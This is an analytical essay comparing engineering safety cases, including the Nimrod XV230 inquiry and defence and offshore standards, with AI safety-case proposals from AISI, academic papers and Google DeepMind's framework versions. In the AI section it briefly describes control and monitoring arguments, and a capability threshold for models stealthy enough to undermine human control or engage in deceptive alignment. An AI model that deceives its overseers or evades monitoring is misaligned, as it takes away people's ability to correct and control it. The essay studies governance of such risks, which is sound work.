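Stating the assumptions lets other people check them. For example, the argument that the W1 will not over-deliver under gravity may assume that the pump hangs no more than half a metre above the patient. If the manufacturer writes this down, a hospital that hangs its pumps higher can see that the argument does not apply to its wards.

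The justification guards against a claim that is true but beside the point. If a manufacturer claimed only that the W1 causes no deaths, it would have to explain why it left out brain damage. Readers may reject the explanation, but they can see that the manufacturer chose to leave it out.

The top-level claim does not have to be about safety, because the same reasoning works for other properties. One team might argue that the W1 keeps patient records confidential, and another that it is available for use 99.9 per cent of the time. These two cases could have the same structure as the safety case and equally good evidence, but neither would show whether the pump can deliver an overdose. A pump that rarely stops could even be more dangerous if it delivers the wrong dose.

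Part 2 sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, but not for the quality of the contents. A manufacturer can therefore include every required element and still have weak evidence.

### The three sources compared

The table compares the offshore regulations, the current defence standard and the definition of an assurance case in 15026.

| Feature | 2015 offshore regulations | Ministry of Defence standard 00-56, Issue 8 | ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 |
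|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Must demonstrate specified points, in any structure | Structured argument | Systematic argument that links evidence and assumptions to the claim |
| Evidence | Enough particulars to demonstrate those points | Diverse and, where practicable, objective | Body of evidence |
| Defined context | A particular installation and its surroundings | A given application and environment | Explicit assumptions, but no set application or environment |
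| Hazard identification | All hazards that could cause a major accident | All hazards within the agreed scope | No requirement |
| Through-life upkeep | Revision when appropriate, and a review at least every five years | Updates through the life of the contract | Not part of the definition |
| Outside acceptance | By the regulator, before operation | By the ministry, as customer | No requirement |

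Acceptance differs between the first two columns because the ministry needs the equipment whose risks it accepts, while the offshore regulator is not the platform's customer. The ministry is also responsible for the people who use the equipment, and some projects need approval from separate military regulators. The definition in the last column doesn't mention upkeep or acceptance, but the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends keeping an assurance case up to date and using it when a customer or regulator decides whether to accept a system.

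A document can therefore be a sound assurance case under 15026 without being a safety case in the legal or defence sense. Suppose an AI developer claims that a model cannot complete a particular series of computer break-ins. The developer states its assumptions, justifies the choice of claim, and provides supporting test results. If the reasoning is valid and the premises are true, the assurance case is sound. To meet the defence definition, the developer would have to argue that a system is safe in a given application and environment. Standard 00-56 would also require the developer to identify the hazards of that use and keep the case up to date. The document would not be a safety case under the offshore regulations either, because they define a safety case by the prescribed particulars it contains about an installation.

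Conversely, an oil company's safety case could satisfy the offshore regulations but not meet 15026 because it does not state a top-level claim or justify its method of reasoning.

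## Did safety engineers keep to the strict meaning themselves?

The safety cases engineers write often fall short of the definition in the law and the standards, and some of the harshest criticism of them comes from within the profession. If ordinary engineering practice fell well short, AI developers who also fall short may have inherited the problem rather than caused it.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

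On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage, and enemy fire played no part. The duct was in a bay that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design decisions made decades earlier. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, added to the hot-air system in about 1979, and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

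The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. Work on it ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The finished safety case presented the aircraft as safe.

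The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how they reached that conclusion. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire at the hot-air duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company implied that it had finished the job and deliberately withheld how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

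Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. *The Nimrod Review* also describes the pressure they worked under, as the ministry's logistics organisation tried to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years at the expense of attention to safety. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, available from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its own work and apologised.

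Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of XV230. Hawkins takes this as evidence that safety cases are crucial when engineers use them effectively. The finding shows that a competent search for hazards would have saved the crew, but it doesn't show that the search had to be a safety case, since any method that made someone look closely at fuel and hot pipes in the same bay might have worked.

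### "Paper safety"

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He meant that organisations were writing documents about safety instead of doing the work that makes equipment safe, and that these documents reassured people who should have been worried. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the same problem a "Paperwork Culture" and uses the Nimrod as its example.

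His complaints went well beyond one aircraft. Project teams routinely paid outside consultants to write safety cases, and some of these consultants had never seen the equipment. The documents were long, partly to justify the consultants' fees, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Safety cases for old aircraft described the aircraft as they were designed and ignored decades of wear. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had contributed nothing to the Nimrod safety case, and very few knew it existed.

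Railway safety cases had already drawn much of the same criticism. Lord Cullen, who had led the inquiry that recommended safety cases for oil platforms a decade earlier, also led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Witnesses told him that operators relied too much on consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to comply with the regulations. One former railway inspector said that audits tended to "chase paper trails", and that people seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen observed that safety cases were tending to become bureaucratic.

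### Risk cases instead of safety cases

Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly, and wanted the ministry to keep the concept. But he recommended calling them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. An engineer asked to write a "risk case" for the Nimrod may be more likely to list what could go wrong than to start from the conclusion that it is safe. Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety researchers at York, had similarly said that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where more work was needed.

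Besides changing the name, Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write the documents themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and he proposed replacing the definition in Defence Standard 00-56 with a single sentence: "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP."

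In a statement, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review*. The ministry rejected the other four, including a new name for the safety case. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, by the MAA External Audit Panel, an outside check on the new Military Aviation Authority, gives the ministry's reasons. Officials said that "safety case" was widely used and well understood in defence and civilian industry, that a new name would cause confusion, and that they could achieve the intent without it. Another of the four rejected recommendations was also about a name, and would have changed "Director General Change" to "Director General Stability".

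Instead, the ministry changed who was responsible for the safety case. Senior officers became duty holders who own the case while an aircraft is in service, and the new authority audits their work. Industry would still provide the initial case for the design. The ministry also accepted the one-sentence definition for military aviation, and the authority expected it to appear in the next issue of 00-56. The 2023 issue nevertheless keeps the structured-argument definition, and the authority's own definition, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group quotes, uses almost the same words.

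The old definition was arguably better. Haddon-Cave's sentence mentions neither argument nor evidence, and the word "confirmation" again encourages whoever writes the safety case to look for signs that the system is safe. If an AI developer proposed his definition today, critics could fairly say it diluted the term.

The ministry never tried the new name, which some AI papers have since revived, so nobody can say whether it would have changed how engineers worked. The evidence on the ministry's alternative is also thin. The MAA External Audit Panel confirmed that the new regulations were in place and that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter or more consistent. Haddon-Cave had complained about this kind of audit, which checks the process but not the product.

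### Criticism from inside the field

In the 1990s, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid were researchers at York, the university where the three critics of AI safety cases work. They warned in *Safety Case Development* that safety cases were becoming larger, more complex and more expensive to produce. They also found no definitive statement of what a safety case was.

Kelly, who did much to develop the GSN diagram notation, returned to the subject in his 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?", which described seven traps. Haddon-Cave summarised them in his speech. The table adds examples for the W1, the imaginary morphine pump.

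| Kelly's trap | What goes wrong | How it might look for the W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic safety case | The authors explain a fault away so that nobody has to redesign anything | "The alarm is quiet, but nurses visit often" |
| Document-centric view | The aim is to produce a document | The manufacturer pays for 600 pages and changes nothing in the pump |
| Approximation to the truth | The argument leaves out the rough edges | A diagram shows every hazard as mitigated, but the hazard log has open entries |
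| Prescriptive safety case | Routine detail takes the place of an argument | The team reuses the text for an older pump |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody looks at the case again | Hospital engineers never see it |
| Imbalance of skills | Someone can write the case, but nobody can challenge it | The reviewer checks only the cross-references |
| Illusion of pictures | An elaborate diagram inspires too much confidence | A director signs because the chart covers a wall |

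Kelly thought the document-centric view was the biggest of these traps. In another paper, he and Ibrahim Habli warned that GSN diagrams can give an "illusion of truth". Habli is also one of the three critics of AI safety cases, so he is comparing AI with an engineering practice that he thinks has flaws too.

In 2017, Drew Rae and Rob Alexander named a more general form of the problem "probative blindness". It occurs when a safety activity makes people more confident than its findings justify. The Nimrod safety case fits. Before it, people believed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Afterwards they had an expensive document that seemed to confirm this, but they knew little more about the hot-air duct. One way to detect probative blindness is to ask whether the activity could have produced a different result if the system were dangerous. QinetiQ would have signed off the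 reports whatever they contained, because it had not read them.

A through-life safety case is often called a "living document", but even that idea has sceptics. On The Safety of Work, a podcast that Rae co-hosts, the phrase is described as a way of getting around the fact that a safety case is a document.

Feakins and colleagues fault AI developers for leaving their evidence until deployment, but railway projects also collected most of their safety evidence at the end, according to conference slides from the professional body for railway signal engineers (IRSE, 2019). Even when a safety manager asked for evidence during development, much of the work was still left until the last weeks or days.

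Fifteen years after the Nimrod report, the engineers Inge, Gardner and Brooking described similar problems in the Royal Navy in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (2024). They write that safety case writers "all too often" bolt a safety case on to an existing product. Many of these writers are consultants with little access to design information, so their documents may miss both the original designers' good work and the hazards that sailors actually face. Minor equipment often gets a lengthy report, yet when complex systems have accidents, investigators find problems that the safety case overlooked.

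Inge and Gardner work for the ministry's procurement organisation, where Inge leads the safety team for ships, so they know the documents well. But they give no figures, so their paper cannot show how common bad safety cases are.

As part of their remedy, Inge and colleagues suggest writing one generic safety case for a whole list of simple equipment with no known hazards. It would rest mainly on how the navy chooses suppliers and monitors quality, plus a qualified person's declaration that this approach suits the items. Anything with a known effect on safety would need more specific evidence. A safety case can therefore be thin without being diluted when the risk is low, but a developer that warns of catastrophic harm from its own models could not use this justification.

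### Confirmation bias and defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, because engineers have to show that their system is safe. She thought certification should instead consist of trying to show that the system is unsafe. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she added that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She preferred prescriptive rules based on past accidents.

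In the same discussion, Leveson claimed that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody has to choose what to tell the regulator. This is too optimistic, because someone still has to decide what counts as a hazard and when the analysis is finished. People can also follow a required process superficially, just as they can pad a safety case.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the offshore safety case regime at HSE, replied to Leveson's 2011 paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agrees that confirmation bias is a problem, but says this is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He objects that she relies heavily on the Nimrod, which he calls a seriously flawed model. He also disputes her statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates, and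 says he found no source for it.

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case supports his point about challenge. It had an independent adviser, but the adviser did not read the reports, and the military did not create a separate aviation regulator until afterwards. But the evidence from Ladbroke Grove shows that formal acceptance is not enough either. Railway safety cases had to be formally accepted, and auditors then checked operators against the accepted document without asking whether it was adequate.

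Other engineers have tried to build the challenge into the safety case by recording "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt part of the argument. For the claim that patients cannot exceed the W1's hourly limit, one defeater could be a hospital record of a patient who got an extra dose, which would contradict the claim itself. Another could be that a technician filled in the test log from memory, which would cast doubt on the evidence. A third could be that the tests were accurate but nobody changed the battery during them, so they may not be enough to support the claim. Whoever writes the safety case must then answer each defeater or admit that it remains open.

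The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests redefining a safety case as an unbiased argument for both the "safe" and "unsafe" characteristics of a system. It compares this to a court, which hears the prosecution as well as the defence. The group is wary of Leveson's proposal to look only for danger, because that could replace a positive bias with a negative one.

Defeaters make it harder to hide a known objection, but someone has to think of the objection first. An author who believes that the aircraft is safe may record only the objections that are easy to answer. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write.

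### What is a safety argument for?

These disputes persist partly because engineers want different things from a safety case. In a 2017 paper, NASA researcher Patrick Graydon described several schools of thought about safety arguments. The word "compelling" in the Ministry of Defence's definition suggests the purpose is to persuade. The SCSC group wants a balanced account that helps someone else decide. It also quotes a definition from the nuclear regulator under which the documents describe a site's risks and the measures against them but need not claim that the site is safe. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries and concluded that hospitals would do best to use safety cases to describe risks, not to prove to a regulator that care is acceptably safe. Leveson complained in 2011 that different definitions of the term "seem to be rife".

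An AI developer that publishes a one-sided argument for its model's safety therefore departs from the SCSC group's proposal, but not obviously from the ministry's definition. Critics who accuse developers of abandoning the engineering meaning need to specify which engineering meaning they intend. Engineers' own safety cases are also commonly criticized for late evidence, missing hazards and uncritical reviews, so finding these faults in an AI document does not show that AI developers introduced them.

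In a mailing-list message, *Fwd: Measurement + Control*, one safety engineer who supports safety cases conceded that the defence "that's not proper use of safety cases" becomes weaker with repetition. But the response to the Nimrod safety case went further than this defence. Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals, BAE Systems apologised, and the ministry created a regulator. They could identify the safety case as a failure because they had a standard to judge it by, and that standard will be lost if AI developers treat the worst engineering practice as the norm.

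The Nimrod safety case is also a reason to be stricter with AI safety cases. It missed a fire hazard that killed 14 people, even though it covered a physical machine with 30 years of service, and had a paid independent adviser and a customer who had to sign it. An AI developer with a new kind of system and no outside reviewer has fewer chances to catch mistakes.

The engineering record also doesn't show how much a good safety case helps. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for HSE which found good support for the view that offshore safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. But major accidents are rare, and he acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that changed after Piper Alpha. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also treat whether safety cases work as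 an open question in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* Developers who cite the record of older industries in support of AI safety cases are therefore relying on a method that has been used for a long time but whose effect has hardly been measured.

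## How has AI governance defined and used the term?

AI researchers began to define safety cases for advanced models in 2024, and most later definitions come from two papers published that year. Feakins and colleagues report that both the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 agenda for safety research, rely on these papers to define the term.

### A "structured rationale"

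Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published *Safety Cases*, the first of the two papers, in March 2024. Researchers had been asking developers for evidence that their systems were safe without specifying what that evidence should look like. A California bill of the time called for a "positive safety determination", which Clymer and his co-authors found equally vague.

Clymer and colleagues introduce the safety case as a method that six British industries use to present safety evidence, citing the 2016 review by Sujan and colleagues. They first define it as a "structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular setting. Later in the paper, they narrow the harm to a catastrophe, and the developer must estimate that the probability of one over a set period is below some threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. They add that this definition applies only to their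 own document, and that others could write safety cases about harms such as bias.

Their method for building a case is closer to engineering practice than the definition suggests. It borrows from failure modes and effects analysis, a technique for working out how each part of a system can fail. The developer defines what it wants to deploy, lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting and divides the system into smaller parts. The developer then assesses the risk from each part alone, followed by the risk from the parts acting together.

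Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four groups:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the system could not cause one given the safeguards around it, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one, but it consistently behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

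A morphine pump with a bag too small to hold a dangerous dose would be an example of safety through inability. Putting a lock on the pump's button would be an example of control, but a pump has no equivalent of deference. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the list as AI systems become more powerful. They rate 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three.

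They also recommend that auditors keep checking each safety case after release and revoke the system's certification if the case no longer holds. They want reviewers to read a "risk case" alongside every safety case, in effect putting the system on trial. Haddon-Cave had proposed "risk case" as a new name for the safety case, but here it means a second document arguing that the system is unsafe.

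### "Safe enough"

The second paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024), stays closer to the engineering source. It defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" for a given operational context, and cites Issue 4 of the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56 (2007) as the source of the definition.

Buhl and colleagues leave out the ministry's requirement that the case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but they restore some of it elsewhere. They say that the case must explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and that reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. They use "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. This makes explicit what engineers already mean by "safe", since they define safety by the level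 of risk that people will tolerate.

The change to the setting matters more. The ministry wants a case for a given application in a given operating environment. Buhl and colleagues merge the two into an "operational context", which need not be restricted to a specific use. In their example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. From this, a reviewer can learn who has access and how the company monitors them, but not what they will use the model for.

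In the same illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million per year. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example, which is 10,000 times higher if the deployment lasts a year. Neither paper proposes its figure as a standard, but two developers could follow the same definition and promise very different levels of safety.

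Buhl and colleagues are less definite about who should check the case. In their summary, an independent third party typically reviews it before a board or regulator decides, but in the body of the paper the reviewer can be internal or external. They also treat through-life work as one option among others, saying that developers in some contexts start the case before the system exists and update it throughout the system's life.

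They do require a safety case to go beyond a company's frontier safety framework, the company's general policy for all its most capable models. A safety case covers one model, and it must show that the model complies with the framework and explain why compliance keeps the risk acceptable. For example, if a company requires extra safeguards only for models above a certain score on a hacking test, the safety case must justify that cutoff.

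### The AI Security Institute's programme

The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. AISI describes a safety case as a structured argument for a system's safety "within a particular training or deployment context", and also quotes the definition in Defence Standard 00-56. AISI's own definition doesn't mention evidence, but it includes training, so it covers an earlier stage of a model's development than the definitions in the two papers.

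AISI thought that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. It planned instead to publish "sketches", which are best guesses at the argument for a particular system. Researchers also wrote "templates", which are rough arguments for developers to fill in. AISI's *Safety Cases* page lists five publications from December 2024 to June 2025, beginning with a safety case template for cyberattack risks.

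Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote that template, a joint project of AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They call a safety case a "structured and substantiated argument" for why a system's risk is acceptable. Their template is an inability argument, which the developer builds in three steps:

1. **Risk models.** The developer describes ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. For example, the model might help a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
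2. **Proxy tasks.** The developer turns each risk model into tasks it can test, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model attacks a practice system. It uses expert opinion or baseline experiments to show that these tasks are a good guide to ability in the real world.
3. **Evaluation.** The developer runs the tasks, with or without a human working alongside the model. The results must show that the model does not raise an attacker to the next level of skill.

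This approach works only for known types of attack, since nobody can write a test for an unforeseen attack. For new types, the template relies on monitoring after release and a written procedure for revising the case.

Goemans and colleagues present the template as a way to make explicit the argument that developers were already making when they relied on test results. The template does not cover biological weapons, loss of control over the model, or the broader claim that the model is safe to release. An engineer might call it one branch of a safety case. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that it is partial, and say that a comprehensive case for a frontier model did not seem feasible at the time.

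In February 2025, Hilton and three AISI colleagues published *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, which connects safety cases to the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In an accompanying post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list three ingredients: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links them. The setting is no longer a separate ingredient. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to be most useful inside companies for now. For example, after someone publishes a way round a model's safeguards, staff could consult the case to see whether the remaining safeguards are enough. But according to the post, researchers do not yet know how to specify the top-level claim, which is where an engineer would start.

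By May 2025, AI researchers were defining the term from each other's work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as "a flexible format for justifying that a system is safe" in its operating environment. For this definition, it cites three AI papers, including the one by Clymer and colleagues, and no engineering source. The paper's method is more rigorous than its definition, because it breaks a broad claim into testable sub-claims.

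The table compares the wording of these definitions with the Ministry of Defence's.

| Source | Argument | Evidence | Safety | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, Issue 4 | "structured argument" | "body of evidence" | "safe" | "given application", "given operating environment" |
| Clymer and colleagues, *Safety Cases* | "structured rationale" | Dropped | "unlikely to cause significant harm" | "a particular setting" |
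| AISI | "structured argument" | Dropped | "safe" | "training or deployment context" |
| Buhl and colleagues | "structured argument" | "evidence" | "safe enough" | "given operational context" |
| Goemans and colleagues | "structured and substantiated argument" | Implied by "substantiated" | Risk is "acceptable" | Dropped |
| *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* | "flexible format for justifying" | Dropped | "safe" | "given operating environment" |

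None of the five AI definitions keeps the ministry's three adjectives.

### Why they chose it

Adopters most often cite flexibility as their reason for using safety cases. AISI points out that AI changes quickly and that developers take different approaches to safety, so each needs room to make its own argument. Test results may be enough while models lack dangerous capabilities, but more capable models will need other kinds of evidence. According to AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, safety cases could work in both situations. Buhl and colleagues add that fixed rules go out of date and that developers know more about their systems than regulators do. Supporters of goal-setting regulation say the same about oil platforms, though a regulator in that industry can refuse to accept the case.

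Another reason is that writing out an argument exposes its gaps. Goemans and colleagues expect even imperfect safety cases to make reasoning more rigorous and to show people exactly where they disagree. AISI notes that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and which safety methods work, and treats this as a reason to publish sketches early so that others can find the gaps.

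*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI's alignment team uses an unfinished safety case as a research plan. The team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel, then chooses what to study next based on the gaps in the case. This use has no obvious counterpart in British regulation, under which an oil company with similar gaps in its case could not start production.

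Feakins and colleagues argue that the rationale for AI safety cases fails if none of the engineering techniques carries over, but several of the reasons Buhl and colleagues give do not depend on how safety cases have performed in other industries. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work there. One of their other reasons is that a developer that writes down its assumptions makes them easier to challenge. These reasons support writing structured arguments, but they do not explain why the result should be called a safety case.

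### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has used the term "safety case" in every version of its framework from 2024 to April 2026, but its commitment has changed. The framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One threshold concerns help with biological or chemical weapons.

| Version | Role of the safety case | What has to wait for a decision | Who decides | Updates after release |
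|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Helps to set a target for the safeguards | No particular model | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Is the assessment of the safeguards | General release | A "corporate governance body" | The company "will" update the case |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Is the assessment of the safeguards | External release, and large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research | A "governance function" | The company "may" update the case |
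| 3.1, April 2026 | Supplements an assessment of residual risk | External release, and high-risk internal use of models that could speed up AI research | A "governance function" | The company "may" update the case |

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes four levels of safeguards for deployment. One is titled "Safety case with red team validation" (a red team is a group that tries to defeat the safeguards). The company would use the safety case to set a target for how robust the safeguards should be, and would then have to show that the safeguards met it. An engineer would expect the safety case to include that demonstration. Google DeepMind called the measures illustrative and had not yet matched them to particular capabilities, so this version did not commit the company to writing a safety case for any model.

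In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind committed to developing safeguards and a safety case together for any model that reached a critical level for misuse, and to withholding general release until a corporate body found the case adequate. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said that all critical capabilities warranted this process. The framework defines a safety case as "an assessable argument showing how severe risks" from these capabilities "have been minimised to an appropriate level", and refers readers to AISI's template and to Buhl and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues had limited the term to catastrophes just for the purposes of their own document, but Google DeepMind made severe risk part of the definition. It deals with other risks under separate policies.

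However, the company said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) omits this statement. It also extends the review from general release to external releases and some internal use. In other respects, the wording is weaker. "Minimised" becomes "reduced", and the company no longer promises to update every safety case after release, saying only that it may do so if monitoring shows a need. Version 2.0 had recommended a safety case for deceptive alignment, but the corresponding section of version 3.0 does not mention one.

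Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the residual risk assessment the main document, "supplemented with a safety case" when a model reaches a critical level. The company still has to write the safety case before release, but the governance function now decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, with the safety case as one input. In defence practice, by contrast, the risk assessments are part of the safety case.

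Version 3.1 also introduces a lower tier of "tracked capability levels", which require a residual risk assessment but no safety case. One of them covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 classed almost the same ability as a critical level. Version 3.1 still gives the company firmer duties for these models, because it adds a rule for deciding whether they are acceptable, which version 3.0 lacked.

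Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treat the severe risk from a model below every threshold as acceptable for release, and require no safety case until a model reaches a critical level. The first AISI template and the illustration by Buhl and colleagues both argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. For AISI, such an inability argument can form part of a safety case. Someone who asks for the safety case of a less capable model could therefore get an inability argument from AISI and be told by Google DeepMind that no safety case is necessary.

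For misuse risks, both versions also let Google DeepMind consider what rival models can do. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It does not require that anyone have judged the rival model safe, whereas the FDA compares a new infusion pump only with one legally on sale.

The company makes the final decision itself. Version 3.1 mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the body or official who decides. The company may involve outside experts but does not need their approval to release a model. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section on governance "thin" and says that the framework still relies on internal judgement. The company does not promise to publish its safety cases. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to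 public safety, the company aims to share information with governments. The framework lists test results and plans for safeguards among the information it may share, but does not mention the safety case.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. A company can publish such a policy without committing to safety cases. Buhl and colleagues found that the four frameworks available in October 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller developer Magic, concentrated on dangerous capabilities, ways to measure them, and the safeguards that each threshold would require. They thought developers could build safety cases from this material.

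When AISI described its programme in 2024, it named two developers that had made safety cases part of their approach, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It did not list OpenAI, although OpenAI had published a framework in 2023. Anthropic used the term "affirmative cases" instead, in a sketch of its policies for ASL-4, a level in its own scale for more capable models. Feakins and colleagues describe both Google DeepMind and Anthropic as having included safety cases in their frameworks, and do not mention this difference in wording.

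Like a safety case, an affirmative case requires a developer to argue that its model is safe rather than wait for someone else to find a danger. But Defence Standard 00-56 and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 set requirements for safety cases and assurance cases, not for affirmative cases. Because Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case", a critic can hold its safety cases to the term's engineering meaning. Anthropic's wording borrows less from engineering, so the critic would first have to show that Anthropic meant the same thing.

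### Proposals for AI law

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways governments could use safety cases. A regulator could require developers to submit them without having the power to block a release. It would learn how the leading companies manage risk, and could gain stronger powers later if future models proved dangerous. Alternatively, a regulator could use safety cases to judge whether developers had met a legal duty to manage risk, as nuclear regulators do. It could also examine a safety case after an accident to decide whether the developer had been negligent.

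Buhl and colleagues also compare safety cases with fixed rules and find neither clearly better. Rules are usually public and easier to enforce consistently. Safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, and an inadequate one may pass because the review depends on judgement. But frontier AI is novel and hard to write rules for. Only a few well-funded companies develop it, so a regulator would have few cases to read and the companies could afford to write them. Buhl and colleagues are less sure that the risk is high enough to justify the cost, because experts disagree about how high it is.

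Lawmakers can also ask for something similar under another name, as British railway law does and the 2024 California bill did with its "positive safety determination". Buhl and colleagues advised governments to start by encouraging companies to write and share safety cases and supporting research and outside reviewers. They asked governments only to consider making safety cases a test of compliance with future regulation.

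## Which parts of the engineering meaning are missing from AI safety cases?

AI researchers left several words out of the engineering definition of a safety case. In a critique published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Feakins and colleagues argue that these researchers also left out much of the method. They accept that AI researchers have borrowed the term, the basic idea and the reasons for using it, but say the researchers' work has moved far from established practice.

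Feakins and colleagues base this on what they call an illustrative list of 13 documents. The documents come from AISI, frontier developers and two AI safety groups (Apollo Research and Redwood Research), or appear among the sources of the International AI Safety Report. Eleven are papers or posts, mostly proposals, sketches and templates. The other two are company policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind policy is version 2.0, which the company has since replaced twice. None of the 13 documents had been formally peer reviewed.

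Critics can use a list like this to show that influential papers have a fault, but not how common the fault is. They are also comparing sketches of safety cases for hypothetical models with engineering practice as described in standards. A fairer test would compare a finished AI safety case with a finished engineering one, which might also have serious flaws, as the Nimrod safety case did.

### Justification at deployment

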